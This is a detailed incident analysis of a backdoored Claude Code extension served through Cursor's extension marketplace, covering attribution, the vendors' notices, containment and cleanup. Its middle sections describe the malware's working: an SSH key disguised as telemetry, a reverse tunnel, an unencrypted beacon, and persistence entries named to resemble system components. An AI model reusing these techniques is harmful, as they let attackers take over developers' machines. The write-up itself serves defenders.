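The security company Socket was more skeptical of the first claims about how the file had spread. Its *Cursor Removes Malicious Claude Code 2.1.313 Extension From Its Marketplace* (2026) examined registry records alongside those claims. The article is time-stamped 9:26 am UTC on October 30, 16 minutes before OpenSourceMalware's post, so a report that the malicious file was in Cursor's marketplace was available at least as early as the post that said it was on Open VSX.

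A registry typically records when each version appeared, which account published it, and often the file's hash. If the registry's hash for 2.1.313 differs from the sample's, the sample is not the registry's file. This check can rule out one registry at a time, but it can't show where the sample came from. It is less conclusive if someone has already removed or replaced the registry's file.

Initial reports suggested that npm, Open VSX and Microsoft's marketplace were also affected, but it later turned out that only Cursor had distributed the malicious extension. *Cursor* (2026), an article on the AI incident site Bot Mutiny, gives this account in its summary of an October 30 report by the security news site BleepingComputer. The summary doesn't identify who confirmed that Cursor was the only distributor.

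### Reports about Anthropic's account

Even if only Cursor had distributed the file, someone could have broken into Anthropic and used its access to put the file there. BleepingComputer therefore said it was unknown how the attackers had published an extension under Anthropic's name and whether they had compromised Cursor's systems or Anthropic's. It had asked both companies, but neither had replied when it published, according to Bot Mutiny.

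Ars Technica appears to have gone further. *What the Cursor Claude Code extension backdoor means* (Owen, 2026) lists its report under the headline "Anthropic VS code extension on Cursor backdoored for nearly 12 hours". The pseudonymous commentator claudenews (2026) responded to the report in *A supply-chain mess that should make everyone flinch*, discussing an attack through "Anthropic's verified Cursor account". According to claudenews, Ars Technica also wrote that Cursor had not explained how the attacker compromised the account. This summary is second-hand and its author is unidentified, so it is weak evidence of what Ars Technica claimed.

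The theory was reasonable at the time because an attacker had used stolen publishing credentials in May to release a malicious version of Nx Console under the project's real name. Cursor's check mark beside verified publishers may also have encouraged the idea of a "verified account". But Cursor's marketplace normally copies its extensions from Open VSX, so Anthropic has no obvious need to upload anything to Cursor. An attacker who can change files in the cache also doesn't need a publisher's account.

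The Hacker News gave both versions of events in one article on October 30. It first reported that researchers had disclosed a compromise of the official extension, and then that the cause was a compromise of Cursor's marketplace. Jenn Gile, a co-founder of OpenSourceMalware, told the site that the malicious version "was pulled very quickly", although it had been available for about 11 hours.

By November 2 the trade press was describing an attack on Cursor's distribution. Arghire (2026), in *Malicious Claude Code Extension Served in Cursor Supply Chain Attack*, reported that an attacker had published the extension to Cursor's marketplace. A supply chain attack reaches its victims through a supplier they trust, such as the maker or distributor of their software, so the term fit what was known about Cursor but would also have fit a break-in at Anthropic.

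### Anthropic's denial

Anthropic's account appeared in The Register on October 30. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* reports that the article quoted a post on X by a member of Anthropic's technical staff, who wrote that the versions on Anthropic's official channels were fine and that only Cursor users were affected. The headline was "Anthropic: That Claude Code extension compromise… couldn't be us".

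Wired's coverage seems to have included a broader denial. According to *A tampered Claude extension is exactly the kind of supply-chain mess* (claudenews, 2026), Anthropic's position in response to a Wired article was that the problem did not come from its systems, its employees' laptops or its official channels. The denial about laptops contradicts the theory that an attacker had got in through an employee.

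Anthropic had an obvious interest in denying involvement, and a company can seldom rule out a break-in within a day. But outsiders could check part of the denial by downloading the extension from an official channel and comparing it with the malicious sample. They could not check Anthropic's internal systems or its employees' laptops, so on October 30 they had to take Anthropic's word for that part.

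According to claudenews, Ars Technica also reported that Anthropic had not publicly warned its customers. A staff member's post on X is easy to miss, and a notice from Anthropic could have helped people who had read that the official extension was compromised. But Cursor was better placed to warn the people actually at risk, because it knew which users had requested the affected versions.

### The clean version 2.1.314

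Anthropic's own release of version 2.1.313 did not contain the backdoor, but readers of The Hacker News could easily have thought it did. Its summary of the incident described a compromised extension that did its damage "before version 2.1.314 replaced it". Anthropic had published 2.1.314, a clean version, by October 30, so the wording could suggest that Anthropic was fixing a bad release of its own. However, Anthropic releases new versions so often that 2.1.314 may have been routine.

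Whatever the reason for the new version number, 2.1.314, it allowed automatic updates to replace the tampered file. If Cursor had restored the genuine 2.1.313 instead, editors with the tampered 2.1.313 would have treated their copy as current and kept it. Owen warned readers on October 31, however, that updating alone was not enough.

### How Cursor revised its notice

Cursor also revised its notice on October 30. The first version is dated October 29 and describes the attack as happening "today", although Cursor wrote in November that it had published the notice on October 30. With either date, the first version was online for less than a day.

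| | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Affected versions | 2.1.313 | 2.1.312 and 2.1.313 |
| Instructions addressed to | anyone who installed the version from Cursor's marketplace during the window | the same group, on macOS or Windows |
| Number of users | at most 5,000 | none given |
| Other products | not mentioned | plugins from the Cursor Marketplace, Grok and other company products unaffected |

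At the end of the revised notice, Cursor said it had updated the indicators of compromise (traces that show a machine may be affected) and clarified which versions were involved. It did not mention that it had also removed the number of users. It may have removed the number because it wanted to recheck it after adding a second version.

Cursor revised the notice but kept its web address and original date, so people who read it a few days apart could cite the same page for different facts. On November 1, Bot Mutiny wrote that Cursor's notice gave no number of affected users, and it credited the figure of 5,000 to BleepingComputer. The notice no longer included a number by then, but the figure had come from Cursor, which had published it in the first version and on X.

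News of the addition of version 2.1.312 spread slowly. On October 31, the day after the revision, Owen still named only 2.1.313, relying on BleepingComputer's report. A Cursor user with a tampered 2.1.312 could have read that article and concluded their machine was safe. Bot Mutiny pointed out that BleepingComputer named one version while Cursor listed two.

Cursor wrote in its first notice that it had "no evidence that other versions of the extension or the official distribution are affected". Within a day, it had to correct the part about other versions. The part about the official distribution remained accurate, but readers on October 29 had no way to tell that it was more reliable. It was therefore reasonable for them to wait for a fuller explanation before treating the official release as cleared.

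### What the November 13 update settled

Cursor gave that explanation on November 13, when it traced the files to its marketplace's cache and a credential stolen from Cursor. It said the attack did not involve a vulnerability in Anthropic's product. The update answered both questions BleepingComputer had listed as open and contradicted OpenSourceMalware's claim about Open VSX. It also attributed no part of the attack to a compromised Anthropic account.

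Cursor did not publish the cache or registry records that others would need to check its investigation, but its account is credible on this point. Blaming a break-in at Anthropic, whose coding agent competes with Cursor's, would have been more convenient for Cursor than saying its own credentials were stolen. Its account also agrees with Microsoft's findings and with what Anthropic had maintained since October 30.

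The early inference failed because an extension's name and version number are ordinary text inside the package, which the editor uses to name the folder where it installs the extension. An attacker can change one file in a genuine release and leave that text intact, so a researcher who opens the folder will find Anthropic's name and a current version number. Looking up that name on Open VSX then leads to the employee who owns the listing. The lookup correctly identifies who publishes the genuine extension, but not who made the copy in the folder.

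To connect a file to its publisher, an investigator needs evidence that depends on the file's contents, such as a matching hash in the registry or a valid signature from the publisher. Download logs can also help by showing which server the editor contacted. On October 30, they would have shown Cursor's marketplace but not the stolen credential behind it.

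## What the code did once the extension loaded

The attacker had added 66 lines of code to the start of the extension's main file. These lines collected details about the machine, tried to open it to SSH logins, sent the attacker a report and set up scripts to restore the connection after a restart. Cursor's notice outlined this behavior, and OpenSourceMalware and Hall worked out the details from the code. All three agree on the main steps. Microsoft's *Inside a malicious Claude Code-branded extension and its persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) describes the same kind of backdoor.

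OpenSourceMalware and Hall analyzed version 2.1.313, but their findings should also apply to 2.1.312, because Cursor's revised notice lists a single hash for the malicious code in both versions.

### When the code ran

An editor loads an extension by running its main file from top to bottom. It then calls a start function in that file, a step known as activation. Hall explains that the attacker's lines came first in the file, so they ran before activation. The user did not have to open the Claude panel, type a prompt or approve anything.

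According to OpenSourceMalware, the extension loads shortly after the editor starts and when its panel opens. A developer who had installed Claude Code months earlier and then stopped using it could therefore have run the malicious code just by opening Cursor after an automatic update.

The malicious code ran only when the editor loaded the extension, and it ran every time. The package had no install scripts, which are small programs that some package managers run during installation. Attackers often hide malicious code in install scripts, so some security tools check for them.

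The code ignored nearly all of its own errors. When one step failed, it went on to the next, and the genuine extension then started as usual. An unhandled error at the top of the file could have stopped the rest from loading, and a user whose Claude panel had disappeared might have looked for the cause.

The added code was a conventional program. No published analysis describes it as using the Claude model, so Claude had no opportunity to refuse or warn the user.

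### What it collected

The code gathered these details:

- the computer's name, operating system and processor type
- the user's account name and the location of their home folder
- the folder in which the program was running
- the email address in the user's settings for Git, the tool most programmers use to record changes to their code
- the computer's public IP address, which identifies its connection on the internet
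- the names of certain environment variables

Together, these details could identify a person and their employer, because many companies name laptops by a fixed scheme and developers often use a work email address for Git. An attacker with reports from many machines could have used these details to decide which machines to access first.

The code looked up the computer's public IP address through two websites that show visitors their own address. It needed them because a computer behind a router usually has only its local network address. Both websites are legitimate services that developers also use, so Cursor pointed out that contacting them is not in itself a sign of infection.

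The code took the names of environment variables but not their values. If a developer's computer had a variable called PAYROLL_DB_PASSWORD, for example, the attacker would have learned that it held a password for a payroll database, but not the password itself. OpenSourceMalware found that the code took at most 40 names, looking for those that contained fragments such as "key", "token" or "secret", or the abbreviations of two large cloud services.

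These names can show which cloud providers and other services a developer uses, but nobody can log in with a name alone. At Fireworks in early October, the intruder had also read the values.

Neither Cursor nor the two outside analyses list source code, saved passwords or conversations with Claude among the data the code collected. But someone who logged in through a working backdoor could have read the variables' values and the user's files, so Cursor told affected users to replace their credentials.

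### The attempt to open an SSH login

The code tried to set up the three things the attacker needed to log in over SSH: an authorized key on the machine, a running SSH service and a way past the router or firewall.

The code first added the attacker's public key to the user's list of authorized keys, creating the folder for the list if there wasn't one. The key was labeled as if it belonged to a telemetry service, software that automatically reports on how a system is running. A developer who opened the list might have assumed that the company's IT department had added the key. The code added the key only if its label wasn't already in the list, so restarting the editor didn't create a duplicate.

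This step needed only the user's permissions, so it should have worked on most machines that ran the code. Cursor uses the key as the main sign that a machine is affected.

The code then tried to switch on the SSH service. On a Mac, this meant turning on Remote Login. On Windows, the code tried to install Microsoft's optional SSH server, start it, and set it to start automatically. This step failed on most machines because the code had errors and lacked administrator rights.

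The code then opened the reverse tunnel from the user's machine to the attacker's server. If the machine's SSH service was running, the attacker could connect back through the tunnel and log in with the key the code had just authorized. OpenSourceMalware notes that whoever controlled the server could use the tunnel regardless of how the server was set up. Depending on that setup, other people might also have been able to reach the tunnel.

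The attack thus involved two pairs of keys. The first let the attacker log in to the user's machine, and the attacker kept its private key. The second let the user's machine log in to the attacker's server to open the tunnel. The private key of the second pair had to be on the user's machine, so the attacker included it in the tampered copies. Anyone who unpacked a copy could find that key, but unlike the first private key, it did not give access to other users' machines.

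SSH normally asks for confirmation the first time a user connects to a server. The code turned this check off, so the connection could open in the background without prompting the user. A network administrator might not have found the connection unusual either, because developers often connect to outside servers over SSH, so its destination was a better clue than its type.

### The beacon

About a second and a half after starting, the code began preparing a beacon, which is a message that malicious code sends to its operator about the machine it runs on. The beacon contained the details the code had collected and the status of the backdoor, such as whether the code had added the SSH key or found it already there.

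The beacon was probably one of the most reliable parts of the attack. It needed no administrator rights or SSH service, only an internet connection that didn't block it. Cursor wrote that the extension sent the machine's details to the attacker even when it failed to switch on SSH. The attacker may therefore have had a list of affected machines, including many they could not enter. Cursor has not published how many beacons reached the server.

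The code sent the beacon over unencrypted HTTP, so anyone able to watch the connection, such as the operator of an office network, could have read it. A company that keeps full records of its network traffic might be able to find out exactly what a particular machine sent.

The code also tried to send the same message to the user's own computer. Only a program already running on that computer could have received it, and the tampered copies are not known to have included one. This part of the code may have been left over from the attacker's testing, but neither Cursor nor the outside analysts explain it.

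The code discarded the operator's server's replies to its beacons, according to OpenSourceMalware. Many backdoors receive commands through such replies and carry them out, but here the attacker could control a machine only by logging in through the SSH tunnel. Where that login was impossible, the beacon still gave the attacker information about the machine.

### How the tunnel was meant to survive a restart

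The tunnel would have closed whenever the user shut down the computer, so the code also set up persistence. It wrote a small script to the user's home folder and arranged for the operating system to start it. The script opened the tunnel and, if the connection failed or dropped, waited about 60 seconds and tried again.

The script retried every minute, so if a laptop lost its connection because someone closed it or moved between networks, the tunnel could reopen soon after the laptop was back online. The script kept retrying even when its attempts failed. On a computer left on all day, that could mean well over a thousand attempts, a steady pattern that a security team could look for in its network records.

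On macOS, the code used a LaunchAgent, as backup tools and other legitimate programs do. The LaunchAgent started the script at login and restarted it if it stopped, so ending the script's process was not enough to get rid of it. The code activated the LaunchAgent immediately, without waiting for the next login. The LaunchAgent's name resembled that of an Apple component.

A user can create a LaunchAgent for their own account without an administrator password. The script then runs with that user's permissions, which are enough to open an outgoing tunnel.

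On Windows, the code first tried to create a scheduled task, which starts a program at a set time or after a certain event. The attacker's task was supposed to run at startup under SYSTEM, the account that Windows uses for many of its own services. Such a task can run before anyone logs in and has far more access than an ordinary user. The attacker's task had nearly the same name as Sysmon, a Microsoft tool that security teams use to record activity on Windows computers.

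Creating a task that runs as SYSTEM requires administrator rights, which Cursor normally doesn't have. If the code could not confirm that the task existed, it put a script in the user's Startup folder instead. Windows runs whatever is in this folder when the user logs in, and the user can add files there without an administrator's approval. On most Windows machines, the tunnel script probably had to rely on this fallback, which gave it only the user's permissions.

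### Why the backdoor could outlast the extension

When a user uninstalls an extension, the editor removes the extension's own files but does not track everything its code has created elsewhere on the computer. The tunnel script, the LaunchAgent and the Windows startup entries were outside the extension's folder, and the operating system could start them without Cursor running. The script had its own copy of the key for the attacker's server, so it did not need any file from the extension and might have kept working even after the user removed Cursor.

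The attacker's entry in the list of authorized keys lasted for a different reason. It stays there until someone deletes it and does not need to run.

These parts also worked independently. If a user deleted the LaunchAgent but left the authorized key, the attacker lost the automatic tunnel but could still log in if they found another route to the machine and its SSH service was on. If the user deleted the key but left the tunnel script, the machine kept contacting the attacker's server.

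Users still had to remove the extension, because its code ran every time the editor loaded it and added the key whenever it did not find the label. If a user deleted the key but kept the tampered copy, the code could have added the key again the next time Cursor restarted. Cursor's cleanup scripts therefore remove the extension as well as the key, the startup entries and any tunnel still running.

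### The Linux branch

The malicious code checked which operating system it was running on and followed the instructions for that system. OpenSourceMalware and Hall found instructions for Linux as well as macOS and Windows. The Linux instructions would have added the same key, tried to start the SSH service and opened the same kind of tunnel. To survive restarts, they used cron, a standard Linux tool that can run programs on a schedule or at startup.

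Cursor lists no tampered Linux package, so the Linux branch appears to have gone unused. The tampered copies that Mac users received also contained the Windows and Linux instructions, which did nothing on a Mac.

It is unclear why the attacker did not replace the Linux package too. Linux would have been an obvious target because it is common on the servers and rented machines that developers use. The attacker may have planned to replace the package later, or taken the code from an earlier project that had Linux targets.

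Hall's statement that the backdoor worked across all three systems describes the code, not the people who received it. The public accounts mention no Linux user who found the attacker's key or script. Such a finding would suggest either that Cursor had missed a package or that the same code had also spread by another route.

### No further download

Malicious code often arrives in stages. A small first program gets onto the machine and then downloads a larger one, which the attacker can change at any time. Investigators who have only the first program may never learn what the second one did.

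OpenSourceMalware found that the code added to the tampered copies downloaded no further program. The extension already contained the tunnel script and the keys, and the only outside text the code fetched and used was the machine's public IP address. Analysts with a copy of the extension could therefore read everything the attacker had automated.

Anything an attacker did by hand after logging in would not appear in the extension's code. With a working tunnel, the attacker could have typed commands, copied files or installed other software.

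## Why remote access mostly failed and what risk remained

The attacker probably could not log in to most of the machines that ran the tampered copies, because the reverse tunnel led back to the machine's own SSH service, which the code usually failed to switch on. According to Cursor's first notice, the extension normally lacked the administrator rights to do so, and the code contained errors. Cursor kept this assessment when it revised the notice on October 30.

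### Administrator rights

Where the extension lacked administrator rights, Cursor concluded, the attacker "could not have logged in through the tunnel".

Many developers have an administrator account on their own laptop, but that alone would not have given the extension these rights. Windows and macOS normally start programs with limited rights even for administrators, and ask for a password or confirmation before a program changes the system. Cursor's exception was an editor started with administrator privileges, which it called "highly unusual circumstances". Windows users can start a program this way from its menu, and some developers do so to get around permission errors. It takes more effort on a Mac, because apps opened in the usual way run as the user. Cursor has not published how many people run its editor as administrator.

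Hall found no exploit, meaning code that uses a software flaw to gain rights the user never granted, in the steps meant to switch on SSH. Hall noted that the code could still have had the necessary rights, because some developers set up their computers to accept administrator commands without a password. On a Mac, however, an error usually stopped the code before those rights could matter.

### Errors in the code

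Hall found that on macOS, the code misread a permission denial as a sign that SSH was already on, so it never tried to turn SSH on.

The attacker's key in a Mac's list of authorized keys is a much better sign of compromise than an attempt to turn on Remote Login, the Mac setting for SSH. Cursor includes that attempt in its list of indicators of compromise, but most affected Macs would have no record of one because the code skipped it. A company that searched only for this indicator could wrongly conclude that a Mac was clean.

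Hall also reported an apparent separate error in the Windows instructions, which would stop the step on a standard installation. As Hall describes it, the error is unrelated to permissions, so the step might have failed even in an editor started as administrator. Cursor's exception, however, covers both systems. Hall's analysis concentrates on macOS, and neither Hall nor Cursor has published a Windows test that would settle the question. Windows users who ran Cursor as administrator should therefore assume that the code could have switched on SSH.

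Cursor's notice puts adding the key, enabling SSH and opening the tunnel in a single item, then says that "this step would fail", which, read alone, suggests that the code never added the key. Further down, Cursor explains that the extension still added the key on machines where it could not enable SSH. The tunnel could also still connect to the attacker's server, according to Hall, but anything the attacker sent back through it would have reached a computer with no SSH service running.

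The administrator requirement is a deliberate protection and would have stopped this step on most machines even without the errors. The errors were luck.

Cursor sounds somewhat more confident that remote access failed than Phorion, which published Hall's analysis. Cursor wrote that the remote access step would fail in all but highly unusual circumstances. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of BleepingComputer's coverage, Phorion concluded that coding errors likely prevented remote access on "many" Windows and macOS systems. OpenSourceMalware was less reassuring than either. It noted that the step might fail without sufficient rights but did not mention the errors, and it listed the attack's impact as persistent remote access.

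Cursor had an interest in reassuring users, but its account is credible because an outside company examined the same code and found specific errors in it. However, the published reasoning covers only what the code would do on an ordinary machine, and nobody has published how many affected machines were set up differently.

### Machines where SSH was already on

The attacker did not need the failed step of turning on SSH if it was already running, because the key and the tunnel required only the user's ordinary permissions. Hall therefore warned against relying on the macOS error as a defense, since the backdoor was "ready and waiting" if the user already had Remote Login on or turned it on later.

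Cursor's phrase "highly unusual circumstances" refers only to when the code could have switched SSH on itself. Cursor's notice does not discuss machines where the user had already switched it on. Having SSH on is not especially unusual for a developer. For example, someone who works on a laptop at home may log in to a more powerful Mac at the office and may use Cursor on both.

Neither Cursor nor Phorion has estimated how many affected computers had SSH on. If 5,000 computers, Cursor's upper limit, had run the code and only one in 50 had SSH on, the attacker could still have logged in to 100 of them. The one-in-50 share is hypothetical.

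Hall's warning is about Macs. Windows computers already running an SSH service may have faced a similar risk, but neither Hall nor Cursor addresses them.

The attacker could have used the tunnels for at most about 33 hours. Cursor's first notice already described the attacker's server as offline, and Cursor replaced that version of the notice at 11:30 am Pacific time on October 30, about 33 hours after the tampered copies first appeared. Cursor has not published when the server went down, so the real limit may be much shorter.

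Turning SSH on later poses a longer-lasting risk. A user who didn't know about the attack might have enabled Remote Login in mid-November to copy files from another Mac. From then on, the computer would have accepted the attacker's key. The tunnel no longer worked, so the attacker would have needed a new way to reach the computer, but someone already inside the same office network might have been able to connect directly.

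### Three cases compared

The table applies Cursor's notice and Hall's warning to three kinds of machine that ran the code, assuming nobody had yet removed what the code left behind.

| Machine | Before the attacker's server went offline | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Editor started normally, SSH off | The attacker could not log in through the tunnel. The code still added the key, set up persistence and sent the beacon. | The tunnel and the beacon no longer work. The key and the startup entries remain, and the key becomes usable if the user turns SSH on. |
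| Editor started normally, SSH already on (described for Macs) | The attacker could log in with the planted key. | The tunnel no longer works. The SSH service still accepts the key from anyone who can reach the machine another way. |
| Editor started as administrator | The code may have switched SSH on, which would have let the attacker log in. | The tunnel no longer works. The key remains, and SSH may still be on. |

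The last entry is an inference. If the code did turn SSH on, nothing in the published accounts suggests that SSH would have turned off when the attacker's server went offline. Cursor does not list the SSH setting among the changes its cleanup scripts undo, so people who ran Cursor as administrator would need to check it themselves.

On Windows, administrator rights could also have let the attacker's scheduled task run under the SYSTEM account.

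The table also shows why users can't easily tell how much danger they were in. They would have to know whether SSH was on at any point while the attacker's server was working, and many don't know whether it is on even now. A company's IT department may have enabled it without telling them.

### What took effect without a login

The tampered copies did some harm even where the attacker could not log in. Hall wrote that the macOS error reduced the impact but the malware was still "a significant threat" because it installed persistence and sent out information about the machine.

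Taking the server offline stopped new beacon reports, but the attacker may already have copied the earlier ones. Their details could make a fraudulent message much more convincing. For example, an attacker who had a developer's work email address and knew from a variable's name that they used a certain payroll database could pose as the database's supplier and ask them to log in on a fake page. There is no public evidence that anyone has used the beacon data this way.

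The startup entries are a smaller problem while the server is offline, because the script can only keep trying to connect. But the script is still an unauthorized program that runs every time the user logs in. Cursor told users to follow its cleanup steps "regardless" of whether the attacker could have logged in.

Cursor also warned that the code's limited collection of environment variables "does not rule out later credential access over the backdoor". This warning matters most for machines where a login was possible, but users often can't tell whether theirs was one, so it is sensible for anyone who finds the key to act on it.

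### No published evidence of a login

Neither Cursor nor the outside analysts have published evidence that the attacker logged in to a user's machine, but Cursor did not rule out such logins in its November 13 update. Cursor wrote that it last saw activity by the attacker on November 1 and that this activity was blocked, but it did not say where the activity occurred. Cursor's own systems seem more likely than users' computers, because the server behind the tunnels had been offline for at least a day by then.

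The Hacker News reported on October 30 that nobody had observed further malicious programs on affected machines. This is mildly reassuring, but the report came only a day after the attack, and an intruder can copy files over SSH without installing anything.

Some later coverage implied more than the evidence supports. The headline of *Cursor victime d'une cyberattaque* (Lazzaroni, 2026) says that hackers were getting into users' computers, but the article's opening says only that up to 5,000 users may have received an extension designed to install a backdoor. The headline is defensible if it means that the attacker's code ran on those computers, but not if it means that someone logged in to them. On November 20, Rojas more accurately described "an attempted SSH backdoor".

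The lack of reports does not prove there were no logins. Cursor could count requests for the extension because they went through its own marketplace, but it would normally have had no record of a login, which would have passed between the attacker's server and the user's computer. The attacker's server may have held records of which machines connected and whether anyone used their tunnels, but Cursor has not said whether it or the hosting provider examined those records.

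The user's computer might also hold evidence of a login, but it would have been easy to miss. The attacker had a valid key, so the SSH service would have treated the login as legitimate. A connection through a reverse tunnel also appears to come from the computer itself, so the login record might not show a suspicious outside address. Computers eventually delete old logs, and someone who cleaned up by running a script may never have checked them.

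A company that found a login might not announce it. It could tell Cursor, the police or its own customers privately, and it might want to finish investigating first. Cursor took two weeks to explain how the attacker got into its marketplace.

Still, the lack of reported logins is some evidence that they were rare. Cursor contacted the affected users, many of whom probably work for companies with security teams, and told them what to look for. If the attacker had logged in to hundreds of machines, at least one victim or security company would probably have reported it. But a few careful logins in the first hours could easily have gone unnoticed.

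## How the incident was contained and what users were told to do

Cursor removed the tampered copies at about 1:35 pm Pacific time on October 29, and its extension marketplace was back online less than 22 hours later. The rest of the work, including replacing credentials and contacting everyone affected, took up to two more weeks.

### Removing the files and rebuilding the marketplace

In its first notice, Cursor wrote that it removed the malicious version "immediately upon detection" and blocked further distribution. The tampered copies had been available for about 11 hours by then, so Cursor apparently took most of that time to notice them. It did not say whether it found the files through its own monitoring or an outside report.

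Cursor then took the whole marketplace offline because it could not yet rule out that whoever had replaced one extension in the cache had also replaced others. During the shutdown, users could not install or update extensions through the marketplace, but installed extensions should have kept working. Pingoru's *Multiple services degraded* (2026), an outside record of Cursor's service problems, lists a problem with VS Code extensions on October 29 and rates it minor.

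Cursor audited access to the marketplace, replaced its keys, rebuilt it and brought it back. It had to replace the keys because an attacker with a working credential could have tampered with the rebuilt marketplace too. Cursor finished all of this before revising the first notice at 11:30 am on October 30.

On the first day, Cursor wrote that it had audited access and confirmed that the attacker had tampered with no other extension. Such an audit normally relies on records of who changed which files, so it can miss unrecorded changes. In November, Cursor wrote that it had validated every other extension as authentic. This suggests that it checked the files themselves, perhaps against the copies on Open VSX, but Cursor did not describe its method. The November result is more reliable, partly because Cursor had missed the tampered version 2.1.312 in its first notice.

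### Taking the attacker's server offline

Cursor worked with the cloud provider hosting the attacker's server to take it down, because removing the extension from the marketplace did not help people who already had it. The tunnel and the beacon both depended on that server, so the takedown cut both connections on every affected machine at once, including those whose owners had not yet heard of the attack.

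The takedown did not change anything on the affected machines, where the scripts would have kept trying to reach the same address. Cloud providers often give old addresses to new customers, so an affected company could have ended up sending login attempts to a stranger's server every minute. This is one more reason to clean up machines that the attacker can no longer reach.

### Notifying users and customers

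Cursor published the notice on its blog and on X, and began sending in-app messages and emails to affected users and to team admins, who manage Cursor for a company. Admins can often do more than individual users because they may be able to search all the company's computers for the attacker's key, and they usually know which other systems depend on a password that needs changing.

Besides the people who received a tampered copy, Cursor had to contact customers whose credentials were in the stolen data. It emailed each affected team's admins a list of the specific keys to replace, and asked the services that had issued those keys to revoke them. Revocation disables a key even if nobody reads the email, but it also breaks any program still using that key, so it helps if the admin installs a new one first.

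Cursor separately notified customers whose support or business data the attacker may have obtained. It also notified users whose coding agent traces were in the stolen data. It told everyone else that if they had not been notified, their data was not in the traces. That assurance holds only if Cursor matched each trace to the right account and its notices reached the users. A former employee, for example, might not have seen a notice sent to an old work address.

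A customer whose notice lists exposed keys needs to replace those keys, while someone notified that they received the tampered extension needs to check their computer.

### Replacing credentials and leaving Fireworks

Cursor replaced every exposed credential of its own that it found, starting with the riskiest. It then replaced all the other credentials in its internal systems, including those it had no reason to think the attacker had. Each change can break a program that nobody remembered was using the old credential, but the attacker had searched old source code, emails and support data, and Cursor could easily have overlooked a password there.

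Cursor also redeployed all its production infrastructure, replacing the running software with fresh copies. Cursor said the attacker never reached those systems, so this was a precaution in case the investigation had missed an intruder. During the response, the company had shut down some internal and product services, which disrupted some features, and it reviewed each service before restoring it. It acknowledged that these shutdowns went "well beyond what the evidence required".

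Cursor moved all its inference traffic away from Fireworks, although it had found no exposure of active requests. It also ended Fireworks' access to every dataset the two companies shared. This second measure relates more closely to the attack, which started with stored data and a key to that data.

Some of Cursor's changes match the advice David drew from the Fireworks incidents for companies that use AI suppliers, which was to limit what each supplier's key can access and where it can be used, send as little data as possible, know where secrets are stored, and practice cutting a supplier off quickly. Cursor tightened network restrictions at its service providers and began scanning its code repositories and other internal data for secrets. Its list of completed measures does not include a general limit on how much user data it shares with suppliers or how long it keeps traces. Such a limit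 could have made this theft smaller, since most of the stolen traces came from the previous year.

Outside forensic experts supported the investigation. In the November update, Cursor did not name them or say which findings were theirs, while Fireworks identified its investigators as Unit 42.

Cursor believes the incident is contained. It last saw and blocked attacker activity on November 1, three days after the tampered copies appeared, so the attacker evidently kept trying after losing the marketplace and the server. By its November 13 update, Cursor had seen nothing further for 12 days. That is encouraging, but it only covers activity that Cursor's monitoring could detect.

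### Whether Cursor knew of the intrusion before October 29

The November update does not make clear when Cursor first detected the attacker. Its numbered list of events begins with the theft that started with the Fireworks key. In the second item, which has no date, Cursor's monitoring systems identify unauthorized activity, and Cursor deactivates the key and starts replacing credentials. The tampered copies appear only in the third item, dated October 29.

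If the list is in chronological order, Cursor already knew it had an intruder when the attacker reached the marketplace, but had not yet replaced the credential for the cache. Cursor may have left that credential until later because it was replacing the riskiest ones first, and a cache of extensions that anyone can download doesn't look like a sensitive target, even though the attacker could do harm by changing the files.

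However, the list is not strictly chronological. The second item also covers the restoration of services, which may have continued after October 29. The first notice begins "Today we identified a security incident involving a specific extension package", which fits a first detection on October 29. But the sentence concerns only the extension, so a company already investigating a wider intrusion could also have written it.

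Other accounts don't show when Fireworks told Cursor. David's timeline of the incidents linked to Fireworks has no entry for Cursor before October 29. According to Greig, Fireworks said it had notified all affected customers. The warnings to Uber and Notion came more than three weeks apart, so Cursor's could have come well before or after the attack on its marketplace.

Cursor's service problems are weak evidence of when it learned about the intrusion. Pingoru lists a major problem affecting multiple services on October 28, the day before the tampered copies appeared. Cursor said it had shut services down on purpose, and if it caused this problem by shutting out the intruder, it would have known about the intrusion by then. But Pingoru gives no cause for the problem, which is one of six it lists from October 28 to 31, and complex online services often fail for ordinary reasons.

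Late detection would not be surprising either, because an intruder with a valid credential can look like an authorized user or program. David reports that in Uber's case, the company's alerts never fired.

The order of the list is a weak reason to suspect that Cursor knew of the intrusion before October 29, but none of this evidence shows that it did.

### Checking a computer for the attacker's key

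Cursor's advice applies to anyone who installed or updated to version 2.1.312 or 2.1.313 from its extension marketplace during the exposure window. The first step is to look for a key labeled "svc-telemetry" in the computer's lists of authorized SSH keys. Cursor's notice includes short checks for macOS and Windows.

The Windows check covers both the user's own list of SSH keys and a shared list for administrators. Microsoft's SSH server normally uses the shared list for accounts with administrator rights, so someone who inspects only the list in their home folder could miss a key that grants access.

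If the check finds the key, the computer is affected. If it doesn't, the result describes the machine as not impacted, which is probably right for most people but can be wrong in a few situations:

- The editor has downloaded a tampered copy but not yet loaded it. The code has not added the key, but it could do so the next time Cursor starts.
- Someone has already deleted the key by hand. The scripts and startup entries may still be there.
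- The check ran under a different user account from the one that uses Cursor, so it looked in the wrong home folder.

For these cases, Cursor's second step helps: Cursor tells users to search their records of installed extensions, network connections and activity on each computer for the other indicators of compromise. Large companies often collect such records centrally. A freelancer with one laptop usually doesn't, but can still check the editor to see which version is installed and when it arrived. Cursor's notice has the full list of indicators, and readers should use the revised version because it covers both releases of the extension.

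Windows Forum's *Cursor Links Claude Code Extension Attack to Fireworks AI Breach* (2026) advised Windows administrators to look for signs of the backdoor rather than assume a machine was compromised. This advice is sensible for any platform, because most copies of these two versions were genuine.

### Isolating and cleaning an affected machine

The next step in Cursor's guidance is to isolate any machine with evidence that the malicious code ran, usually by disconnecting it from the internet and the office network. This shuts out any intruder still using the machine and keeps them from reaching other computers through it. The server takedown made isolation less urgent, but someone who had logged in earlier could have installed another way back in.

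Isolation also gives a company time to copy the machine's logs. The five steps in Cursor's first notice don't include this, but it is best done before cleanup, which removes some of the evidence. To find out later whether anyone logged in, an investigator will need to know when the key appeared and what happened afterwards.

The next step is to run Cursor's cleanup script for the affected operating system. Mac users should run theirs from the affected account and not as root, the administrator account with full control of the system, probably because the key and the LaunchAgent are in the user's home folder and a script running as root could look in root's home folder instead. Windows users need to run theirs as an administrator, presumably because the script may have to delete a system-level task or edit the administrators' key list.

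Both scripts exit with an error status if they could not remove everything. Someone running one by hand may not notice this, but management software can collect that status from hundreds of computers and show an administrator which ones still need attention.

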